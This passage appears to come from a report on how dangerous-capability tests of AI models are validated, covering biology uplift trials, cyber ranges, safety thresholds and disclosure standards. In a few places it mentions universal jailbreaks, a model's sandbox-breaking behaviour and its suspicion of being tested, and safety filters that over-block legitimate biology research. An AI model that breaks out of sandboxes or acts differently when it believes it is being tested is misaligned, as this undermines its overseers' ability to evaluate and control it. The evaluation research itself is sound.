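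The figure in the last column even rises, almost back to the original 20 percent. If the tasks worked, a safe model would pass each one 30 percent of the time and would probably pass a few out of ten, so an unbroken run of failures suggests that the tasks are flawed. The chance that they are flawed is 46 percent after one failure and 96 percent after ten. Real flaws seldom affect every task equally, and one that affected only some of the tasks would do less damage. But an evaluator who treats ten failures as independent evidence of safety would put the probability of danger below 0.01 percent when it might be 19 percent.

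Safety engineers have long combined different kinds of arguments to try to increase confidence in a safety claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, analyse this practice for software and compare it to building a system from several versions of a program, in the hope that the versions won't all fail together. For a dangerous-capability test, a second practice network from the same designers adds little. A trial with people, or a review of the model's records by someone who had no part in designing the tasks, is less likely to share the first test's faults.

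Checking the task can be more useful than adding to it. Suppose the official's next model fails the practice network once, which lowers her estimate from 20 percent to 11 percent. If she then has a skilled engineer attempt the same network and finds that the task works, her estimate falls to 3.4 percent. If the engineer finds a fault that would stop anyone, the failure is no evidence about the model, so her estimate returns to 20 percent, and she knows what to repair before the next test.

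## How test results compare with trials and real events

A skilled engineer can tell the infrastructure official whether her practice network works as a test, but not whether success on it predicts success in a real plant. To learn that, she needs results from something closer to a real attack. In biology, the closest public evidence comes from trials in which people attempt harmless versions of dangerous tasks. Cyber evaluators also have realistic practice networks and records of real software flaws.

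### Trials with written plans

In the early uplift trials, people wrote plans or answered questions. For a 2024 study, RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. In a review of public uplift studies, Vaccaro and colleagues report that the plans written with a model scored 0.94 times as high as those written without one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Each condition had only four to six teams, so one unusually good team could have changed the result. The models are also long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

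Effects were larger in later trials, but the evidence is not much firmer. Anthropic reported that people who drafted plans with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 times as high as people without it. When Anthropic tested the same model again alongside its successors, the ratio was 1.5 and not statistically significant. Something other than the model must explain the gap, perhaps the participants, the grading or chance. The number of participants is missing from four of the nine evaluations in the review, which makes such gaps hard to interpret. Even a reliable ratio would compare only the plans' scores, not how many people could carry the plans out.

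### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether help from AI carries over to practical work. A team member, writing for METR (2026), describes the question as whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks they could not otherwise do.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading models of the time and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

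Participants attempted five tasks, all safe stand-ins. Three formed a core sequence that represents the essential part of a more dangerous procedure. Staff set the goals but gave no technical instruction, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The graders did not know who had used a model.

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
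| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the first core task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Completed the first core task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Hong and colleagues registered the first row as the main outcome before the trial began. Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, and it is one of many comparisons. It also excludes people who dropped out, whose reasons for leaving may have differed between the groups. Still, other results point in the same direction. The model group finished the first core task about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Models seem to have helped people start and get further, even though no more of them finished.

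### What nine completions can show

The ratio of the completion rate with models to the rate without them is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models reducing completions by about three quarters or multiplying them by 2.6.

The internet group had five completions, so the model group would have needed 13 to pass the trial's statistical test at the usual 5 percent level. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

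Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the effect is positive. The interval for finishing the core sequence has the same upper limit by coincidence. The pooled estimate uses much more information, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished.

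Multiplying the 1.42 across the steps of an attack would also be a mistake. Three independent tasks would give 2.9, but the same statistical model estimates only 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate is presumably lower because models help more with some tasks than others, and people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the next.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend first choosing the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase, and then checking whether the data exclude it. All three intervals from the trial end well below five, so it is reasonably good evidence that these models did not give these novices a fivefold uplift, but it cannot exclude a doubling.

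Other users might have benefited more from the same models. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image to a model, although the work included judging things by eye. Some hardly used the models at all. But those who used them more did not do clearly better on the first core task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

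The work in the trial was also easier than it would be for an attacker, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

### Why better scores did not bring more completions

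Models from the same period helped novices much more with computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it is not comparable with the 1.42 from the laboratory. An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the ratio of success rates. For the first core task in the laboratory trial, the ratio of success rates is 1.25 but the odds ratio is about 1.8. The ratio of accuracies on the computer problems is about 3.4, still more than twice the laboratory estimate.

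Novices using models generally scored lower than the best model did alone. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices with models scored 25 percent. The main exception was a general exam on which novices with models beat the best model, but a few participants had found its questions online. A model's own score can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice, even on written tests.

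Uplift also depends on what resources the comparison group has. On one long problem, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper, and the group with model access did no better than the group without (53 against 58 percent). They suspect that providing the paper removed the need for a search that models would otherwise have helped with. This is plausible but uncertain, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

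Lack of manual skill is the obvious explanation for the weak laboratory result, but bad advice from the models seems to have contributed too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reported on a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem on one of the core tasks, where participants with access to models asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

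The two explanations have different consequences for test design. If bad advice held people back, evaluators can put the same questions to each new model and see when the advice becomes good enough. If people lacked manual skill, better answers on such a test would make no difference in the laboratory. The new analysis resembles SecureBio's own proposal for cheap tests built from the records of a trial. But only another trial can show whether better advice leads to more completed tasks, and there seems to be no public laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models.

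### A computer task checked in a laboratory

*ABC-Bench* is a rare case in which researchers tested a model's answer to a task in a laboratory. Its three tasks all require both biology and programming. For comparison, the researchers hired biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming, and gave them up to five hours per task.

| Task | Experts' average score | Experts counted | Models |
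|---|---|---|---|
| Routine design problem | 33% | 12 | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, but refused over half of the samples |
| Problem with no published solution | 22% | 13 | The models' weakest task; three models refused every sample |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 20% | 9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 100% |

According to *ABC-Bench*, all the models beat the median expert on all three tasks, but this can't be true of the three models that refused every sample of the second task. The scores also leave out refusals, so they measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

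The experts' scores are a low standard for comparison. Some of their errors were in the programming and others in the biology, so a biologist working with a programmer might have avoided many of them. The experts also used nearly all the available time, so a longer limit might have helped. The comparison shows that the models combine two skills few individuals have, not that they know more biology than the experts.

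For the robot task, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the programs for three real experiments, and all three worked. Three is a small sample, and even if the true success rate were only 37 percent, three successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulator. The researchers think this is because it didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory a person ran each program and passed the error messages back to it until none were left. Because of this extra help, the comparison is not a clean test of the simulator, but it does show that a simulated score can understate what a model achieves with an ordinary human assistant.

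The robot also did the manual work that novices struggled with. A computer score probably predicts laboratory results better when a machine carries out the answer than when an untrained person does. The researchers tested only one of the three tasks in a laboratory, and that task is harmless and well documented.

Test makers are also trying to make computer tasks more like everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of real results. Tasks that use raw data could detect bad advice about a failed experiment, but they can't show whether a novice can act on good advice.

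### Cyber ranges as a partial simulator

Cyber evaluators can get much closer to the real environment. One of UK AISI's cyber ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

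In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five. Results on a second range, which includes industrial control systems like those in the official's plants, are evidence that the improvement was real. The newer version completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it.

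The earlier version's failure on the second range was less reassuring than it looked. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was almost no evidence about its ability to attack control systems. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the newer version was also the one Anthropic had given to partner companies in early April, so UK AISI's first result was for a weaker model than the one already in use.

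The ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. Each attack starts with the attacker already inside the network. The networks are small and have no defensive tools or staff fighting back, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI noted in July 2026 that its ranges still lacked these defences. It concluded from the April result only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. The test was too hard in one respect, because the model's results were still improving when it reached the limit on computing.

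*AgentCyberRange* (2026), another range, includes defences on individual machines. It found that AI systems completed a substantial share of the tasks, but their results varied a lot from one run to the next, they had trouble with long chains of steps, and they left warning signs when defences were active. The paper calls them "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Because this range is also artificial, its results show that defences can change a score, but not how often a real security team would stop an attack.

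Results on different sets of test tasks can also agree with each other without showing what happens in real attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI used a separate set of shorter cyber tasks to estimate that the length of task models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. METR's software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The agreement is good evidence that the underlying skills are improving quickly, but both figures come from proxy tasks, and UK AISI acknowledges that they do not show how the skills will translate to defended, real-world systems.

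Trials with people go out of date quickly in this field. In a RAND study, participants used chatbots from August 2025 on a set of hacking puzzles for up to eight hours. The researchers found no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder puzzles. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues later gave the same puzzles to AI agents available in April 2026 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agents solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with little guidance and no cyber expertise from the user.

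Some of this change comes from better models and some from letting the model do the work itself instead of advising a person. The biology trial could become outdated in the same way where machines can do the manual steps, but a new chatbot will not improve a novice's manual skill. The RAND result also still comes from puzzles. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, although such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

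### Real software flaws and incidents

Researchers can also count real outcomes in cybersecurity. Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview's test scores with public records of software flaws. On an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. The rise came just as companies began using the model to check their software, which appears to confirm that the scores predicted a real effect.

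However, the benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw, while the records count discovered flaws. A model could improve much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them, or the reverse. Companies also spent much more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked.

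Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them is uncertain. A better check would give an older and a newer model the same software and budget. This would show how well defenders can find flaws, but an evaluator would still need records of attacks to see whether criminals had gained as much.

AI developers and UK AISI have published reports on the 2026 incidents with AI agents. These incidents are evidence that abilities seen in tests can also work on real systems, but they don't show how often they work or against which defences.

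### Predicting uplift without another trial

Trials take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Here U is uplift, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. Evaluators would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold.

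There have been too few trials to show that a benchmark predicts uplift. The review contains only two biology tasks with comparable results for three models. On one, the ratio was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. On the other, which involved drafting plans, it was 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. With only three results per task, almost any three benchmarks would fit them exactly, including ones that have nothing to do with biology. The laboratory trial adds only one uplift estimate, for a mixture of models. Researchers would need trials with many models that differ in ability, and would need to write down their predictions before each trial.

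### Predicting one task from another

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a safe task predicts results on a different task. They describe each task by 18 numbers, such as how complex it is, how much biology it requires and how easily others could detect it, and use these to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to find how similar two tasks must be for results on one to predict results on the other.

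The output is the probability that a proxy task with similarity S to its target is a valid predictor:

$$P(\text{valid} \mid S) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 S)}}$$

In the paper's worked example, a harmless laboratory design task stands in for a more sensitive planning task. Their similarity is 0.78, which gives a probability of 0.88 that the proxy is valid. But Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the values of β for illustration. With those values, the probability ranges from 0.68 for a proxy with no similarity to its target to 0.91 for a perfectly similar one. The 0.88 therefore depends more on the assumed values than on the similarity of the tasks. The similarity formula also needs correcting, because as printed it doesn't generally give a task a similarity of 1 with itself.

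The paper sets two different standards for a "valid" proxy. The main text requires an R² above 0.25, but the appendix requires only a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. A proxy could meet the appendix's standard while leaving about 94 percent of the variation unexplained.

Either standard would take a lot of data. Researchers need about 30 pairs of tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 (an R² of 0.25), and about 120 pairs for a correlation of 0.25. Each pair requires uplift measurements on both tasks, and the laboratory trial needed 153 people and eight weeks to measure five tasks imprecisely. The method is more practical for short computer tasks, at least to begin with.

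Even with enough data, the last step would still be an extrapolation, and the worked example shows why. The table lists the difference between the proxy and its target on each of the four groups of features, rated from 0 to 1.

| Features | Examples | Difference between the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking required | Complexity, expertise | 0 to 0.1 |
| Fields of knowledge | Programming, biology | 0.1 |
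| Resources | Tools, coordination | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Risk | Detectability, reversibility | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The proxy and the real task are alike in nearly everything except risk, because evaluators choose proxies that are safe. Researchers can measure uplift only on tasks they are allowed to run, and nearly all of those are low in risk. Their data would therefore contain very little information about how secrecy, irreversible mistakes or large scale affect how much a model helps.

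Those features could change uplift in either direction. An attacker who has to work in secret can't ask colleagues for help, so a model that replaces them might help him more than it would help a volunteer in a trial. He also can't openly order supplies or repeat a failed attempt many times, so good advice might help him less. A proxy that predicts results on a hundred safe tasks almost perfectly could therefore still be wrong about the dangerous one.

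Evaluators can extrapolate less by testing on systems closer to the real one. UK AISI had models search a staging copy of its research platform for security weaknesses, and the models helped staff find and fix several real ones. The infrastructure official could compare results from her practice network with results from a copy of a real plant's network, and then with results from an authorised test on the plant's own office systems while its security staff are on duty. If the same models did well on all three, she would have much better grounds for trusting the practice network. She would still have to extrapolate to an attack by an insider who means to cause damage, because no operator will let her test that on a running plant.

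## How developers and regulators decide on unvalidated tests

Neither the infrastructure official nor a developer with a finished model can wait for an attack on a real plant before deciding. Both need a rule for what to do if the tests don't settle whether the model is dangerous, and they should write it down before the results arrive. The rule can matter more than the score, because the same weak tests lead to few safeguards if a model counts as safe until someone proves it dangerous, and to many if it counts as dangerous until someone rules the danger out.

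### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety policy put the burden of proof on those who thought a model was safe. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had to strengthen its protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The policy therefore included a safety margin, but the announcement doesn't specify its size.

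Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company decided in May 2025 to activate stronger protections. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need these protections, but it had improved on proxy tasks for biological weapons. Anthropic treated the improvement as an early warning and began preparing the protections for its next leading model before it knew whether that model would need them.

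Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks. Some of the outside experts who probed it for dangerous help also reported that it behaved "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, so it activated the stronger protections as a precaution, although neither finding showed that the model had this ability. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

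The threat model shaped the protections as well as the tests. Anthropic consulted specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, and concluded that a model would add to the danger mostly by helping with long processes over many exchanges. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards, and did not try to block every fact that is easy to look up. If the specialists were wrong about how an attacker would use a model, both the tests and the protections could fail. The first filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold included three other classes of weapon.

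Anthropic listed several things it was still unsure of, such as how long an attacker would need access to the model and how many potential attackers there were. No proxy task can measure the number of attackers. But the company could remove the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so it needed less evidence to add them than it would have needed for a decision that was hard to reverse.

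Anthropic was more confident about the next level up, announcing that it had ruled out the need for its ASL-4 protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that its May 2025 policy still didn't define it publicly. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels work. The reply explains the change, but readers still couldn't see which protections Anthropic had decided Opus 4 didn't need.

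### Anthropic's reports from autumn 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic no longer treated help with known weapons as an open question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a published report on the model's tests, distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, mainly because it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against a CB-2 finding. Those weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. Because the assessment relies on this comparison, a mistake about Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5.

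Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. To assess the risk of novel weapons, it relied partly on an exercise in which teams worked with the model on harmless research problems. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the reports without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. However, no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

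An open-ended exercise with specialists is much better than a written test for assessing a claim about replacing scarce expertise. But the graders estimated the time saved, and the participants guessed how they would have done without the model. The estimated time saving nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, so someone had to judge that feasibility mattered more.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher score would have changed it. A developer that doesn't set that score in advance can judge every improvement too small to matter. Five successive improvements of 20 percent would make the fifth new model about 2.5 times as good as the starting point.

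The definition of danger can change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He finds this reasonable as the main scenario but worries about ignoring other paths. Evaluators can design better tasks for a narrow threshold, but a model that opened up a different path might not cross it. Mowshowitz also expects developers to rewrite a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If a developer does this after seeing the scores, outsiders can't easily tell whether the revision is an honest correction.

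Anthropic supplemented its own tests with outside testing and other evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. To assess its behaviour, Anthropic also used monitoring during training, records of internal use and studies of the model's inner workings. It needed this other evidence because, more often than other recent Claude models, this one expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and adding more tests it could recognise would not solve that problem.

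### A threshold met by forecast

Another of Anthropic's thresholds is met if AI has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. This is an indirect danger, because faster progress could make other risks worse. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated that the model had not met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". One day later, in an amended share prospectus, the company announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, finds the two statements compatible, because the first is about one model and the second is a forecast about the company's future research.

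Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as already meeting the threshold. He cites an estimate that AI progress has sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeat calculations, the result was 2 or more.

Whether 1.88 is low enough depends on the decision rule. A developer who goes by the best estimate would conclude that the threshold of 2 has not been reached. One who wants 95 percent confidence of being below 2 would need a best estimate of about 1.7 or less, given the same uncertainty. This safety margin should be larger when the measurement is less precise.

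Anthropic has a reasonable counterargument that the estimate of 1.88 may be too high for this purpose. In the system card for Opus 5.5, it describes the test as a sustained doubling "attributable" to AI, and overall progress can also speed up for other reasons, such as more computing power. But the policy applies to a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, so a measurement just below 2 doesn't settle whether the policy applies. The company warns in its prospectus that it may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened. A threshold based on expectations can give earlier warning, but outsiders then have to judge a forecast because they have no task to rerun.

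### What published reports leave out

Readers often struggle to see how a developer got from its test scores to its conclusion. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It published its o3 model's results on four tests of biological knowledge and problem-solving, and o3 matched or beat experts on three of them. OpenAI did not explain why it concluded that o3 could not yet give novices that much help. The conclusion may well have been right, since passing a knowledge test is weak evidence of danger, but readers could not work out OpenAI's reasons from the scores.

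Also in 2025, Google DeepMind made a bottleneck argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through key stages. It mentioned open-ended testing by experts but published scores only from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether the model was weaker than an expert, or as strong as one but safe for some other reason. Anthropic named thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain them or identify which tests determined its conclusion.

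Small reporting choices can also change a result greatly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. Both scores can be correct, but readers need to know which one matches the threat model.

Developers' general safety policies have similar gaps. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored twelve such policies on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. No company scored above 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 percent, so higher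 scores seem feasible now.

These percentages measure written commitments rather than safety, since a company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI based its criteria on a risk management framework that its own staff had helped develop, and a reviewer with other priorities might have ranked the companies differently. The finding about vague risk limits depends less on the scoring system, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a measurable limit.

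Developers have good reasons to withhold some detail. Anthropic did not publish the specific threat models behind its Opus 4 decision because it feared that doing so would encourage attempts at misuse. An ordered list of bottlenecks would help an attacker, and published test questions can end up in a model's training data. These risks justify keeping the tasks and detailed attack paths secret, but not leaving out the range of possible scores, the number of attempts or the result that would have changed the decision.

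Anthropic's August risk report uses a more useful structure to assess misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. It divides the argument into numbered claims, including one that the threat modelling is sufficient, and has a section on limitations. A critic can then dispute a particular claim instead of the overall verdict.

### Comparing thresholds across developers

Even well-explained results are hard to compare if developers use different thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes three companies' policies on cyberattacks.

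| Policy | What triggers stronger measures |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level (April 2025) | The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level (April 2025) | The model can attack many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model provides enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
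| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold |

A model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. Anthropic's practice has changed since February. It applied a cyber "Tier 2" to Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model had not reached it. Mowshowitz again asks which results would have changed that judgment.

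*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes converting such thresholds into expected yearly harm, using risk models like SaferAI's. For each route of attack, analysts would estimate the harm with and without AI, and add up the differences. They would then multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model:

$$\text{added harm} = s \times \sum_j \left(H_{j,\text{ with AI}} - H_{j,\text{ without AI}}\right)$$

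Here H is the expected yearly harm from route j, and s is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's own service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would add $400 million of harm a year through such a service. If s were 0.2 for a release to vetted customers only, the harm would fall to $80 million. If s were 3 for published weights, which users can copy and strip of safeguards, it would rise to $1.2 billion. The same test result could then justify one kind of release but not another.

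The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. California's law on advanced AI counts damage of more than $1 billion from one incident as catastrophic. An increase of $1 billion would be 0.2 percent of the yearly estimate, far less than the uncertainty in it, so nobody could detect the increase from the total. Analysts would have to estimate each route to harm separately, and the paper's values for these routes are only illustrations. According to the paper, the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number.

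A shared threshold would still let an auditor compare developers and would make it harder for them to compete by weakening their standards. It would not make the tests valid, since every developer could be using the same poor proxy task.

### False alarms and missed danger

Precaution has had drawbacks for users of Anthropic's models, because filters that block dangerous biology also block legitimate research. In August 2026, the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked on one model by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Help Net Security reports a further reduction in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks in early testing than the previous version. Anthropic says that the new version's safeguards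 are just as robust. If that is right, more than half of the previous version's blocks added little or no protection.

Comparing an attack's probability p with C/H, the cost of safeguards divided by the cost of an attack, assumes that the safeguards always work. If they stop only a share e of attacks, they are worth having when:

$$p > \frac{C}{e \times H}$$

Suppose an attack would cost 500 times as much as the safeguards. Perfect safeguards would be worthwhile if the probability of an attack were above 0.2 percent, but safeguards that stop only 40 percent of attacks would need a probability above 0.5 percent. Halting development costs far more than adding a filter, so a developer can reasonably add filters based on a proxy task and still continue developing the model.

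Developers can also limit the harm from a false alarm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. When Fable blocks a request in one of these fields, the user gets an answer from an older model instead of a refusal. This arrangement helps established laboratories more than students or small companies that can't easily prove who they are. It also makes safety depend on how well Anthropic checks applicants, which capability tests don't measure.

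Developers notice false alarms much more easily than missed danger, because blocked researchers complain the same day, while a dangerous request that gets through a filter may cause no visible harm for years, or ever. Developers therefore see many reasons to loosen their safeguards and very little evidence that they have loosened them too far. Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against cyber jailbreaks for Opus 5.5 while it worked to reduce false alarms. Attempts by outside experts to get past the safeguards can provide some of the missing evidence if the developer repeats them each time it loosens a filter.

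### What laws and reporting standards require

Laws and official guidance mostly cover how developers choose and report tests, and leave the choice of tasks to developers. The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Auditors have compared benchmarks with the code because it lists risks to assess, but it does not prescribe tasks. Under the code, developers should use tests that measure what they are meant to measure, are informative about conditions outside the test, and can be reproduced by others. They should also include open-ended testing for unexpected abilities.

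The code calls for evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the hazard. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Developers must set measurable risk levels with a safety margin and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The full explanation goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see much less of it.

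California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. SaferAI's reviewers say it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company can hardly break a promise to act "as appropriate", so these fines may encourage vague wording unless regulators also set minimum standards for the frameworks.

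US federal guidance is voluntary. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a draft from January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology advises developers to describe who might misuse a model and how, and to base their measurements on those threats. This resembles the threat modelling that Gekker and colleagues recommend, but it leaves open which proxy tasks are good enough.

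The most specific reporting requirements come from STREAM, a voluntary standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts. It first covered benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. STREAM asks developers to connect each test to a threat model, explain how they built and graded it, and describe how they got the model's best performance. It also asks for human scores for comparison and an explanation of how the results led to the developer's conclusion. Following STREAM doesn't ensure that a developer chooses good tasks, but it makes outsiders much more likely to notice poor ones.

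### What a report should disclose

An outsider who wants to judge a choice of tasks needs the following information:

1. The exact claim that the tests are meant to support, including the kind of actor, the harm and the period it covers.
2. The reason for choosing each task, the step it represents, and whether it is easier or harder than that step.
3. Known omissions, such as paths, actors and physical steps that no task covers.
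4. The number and fields of the experts who chose or graded the tasks, their ties to the developer, and any disagreement that remained.
5. Evidence that the tasks work, such as results from skilled people and from a model known to have the ability.
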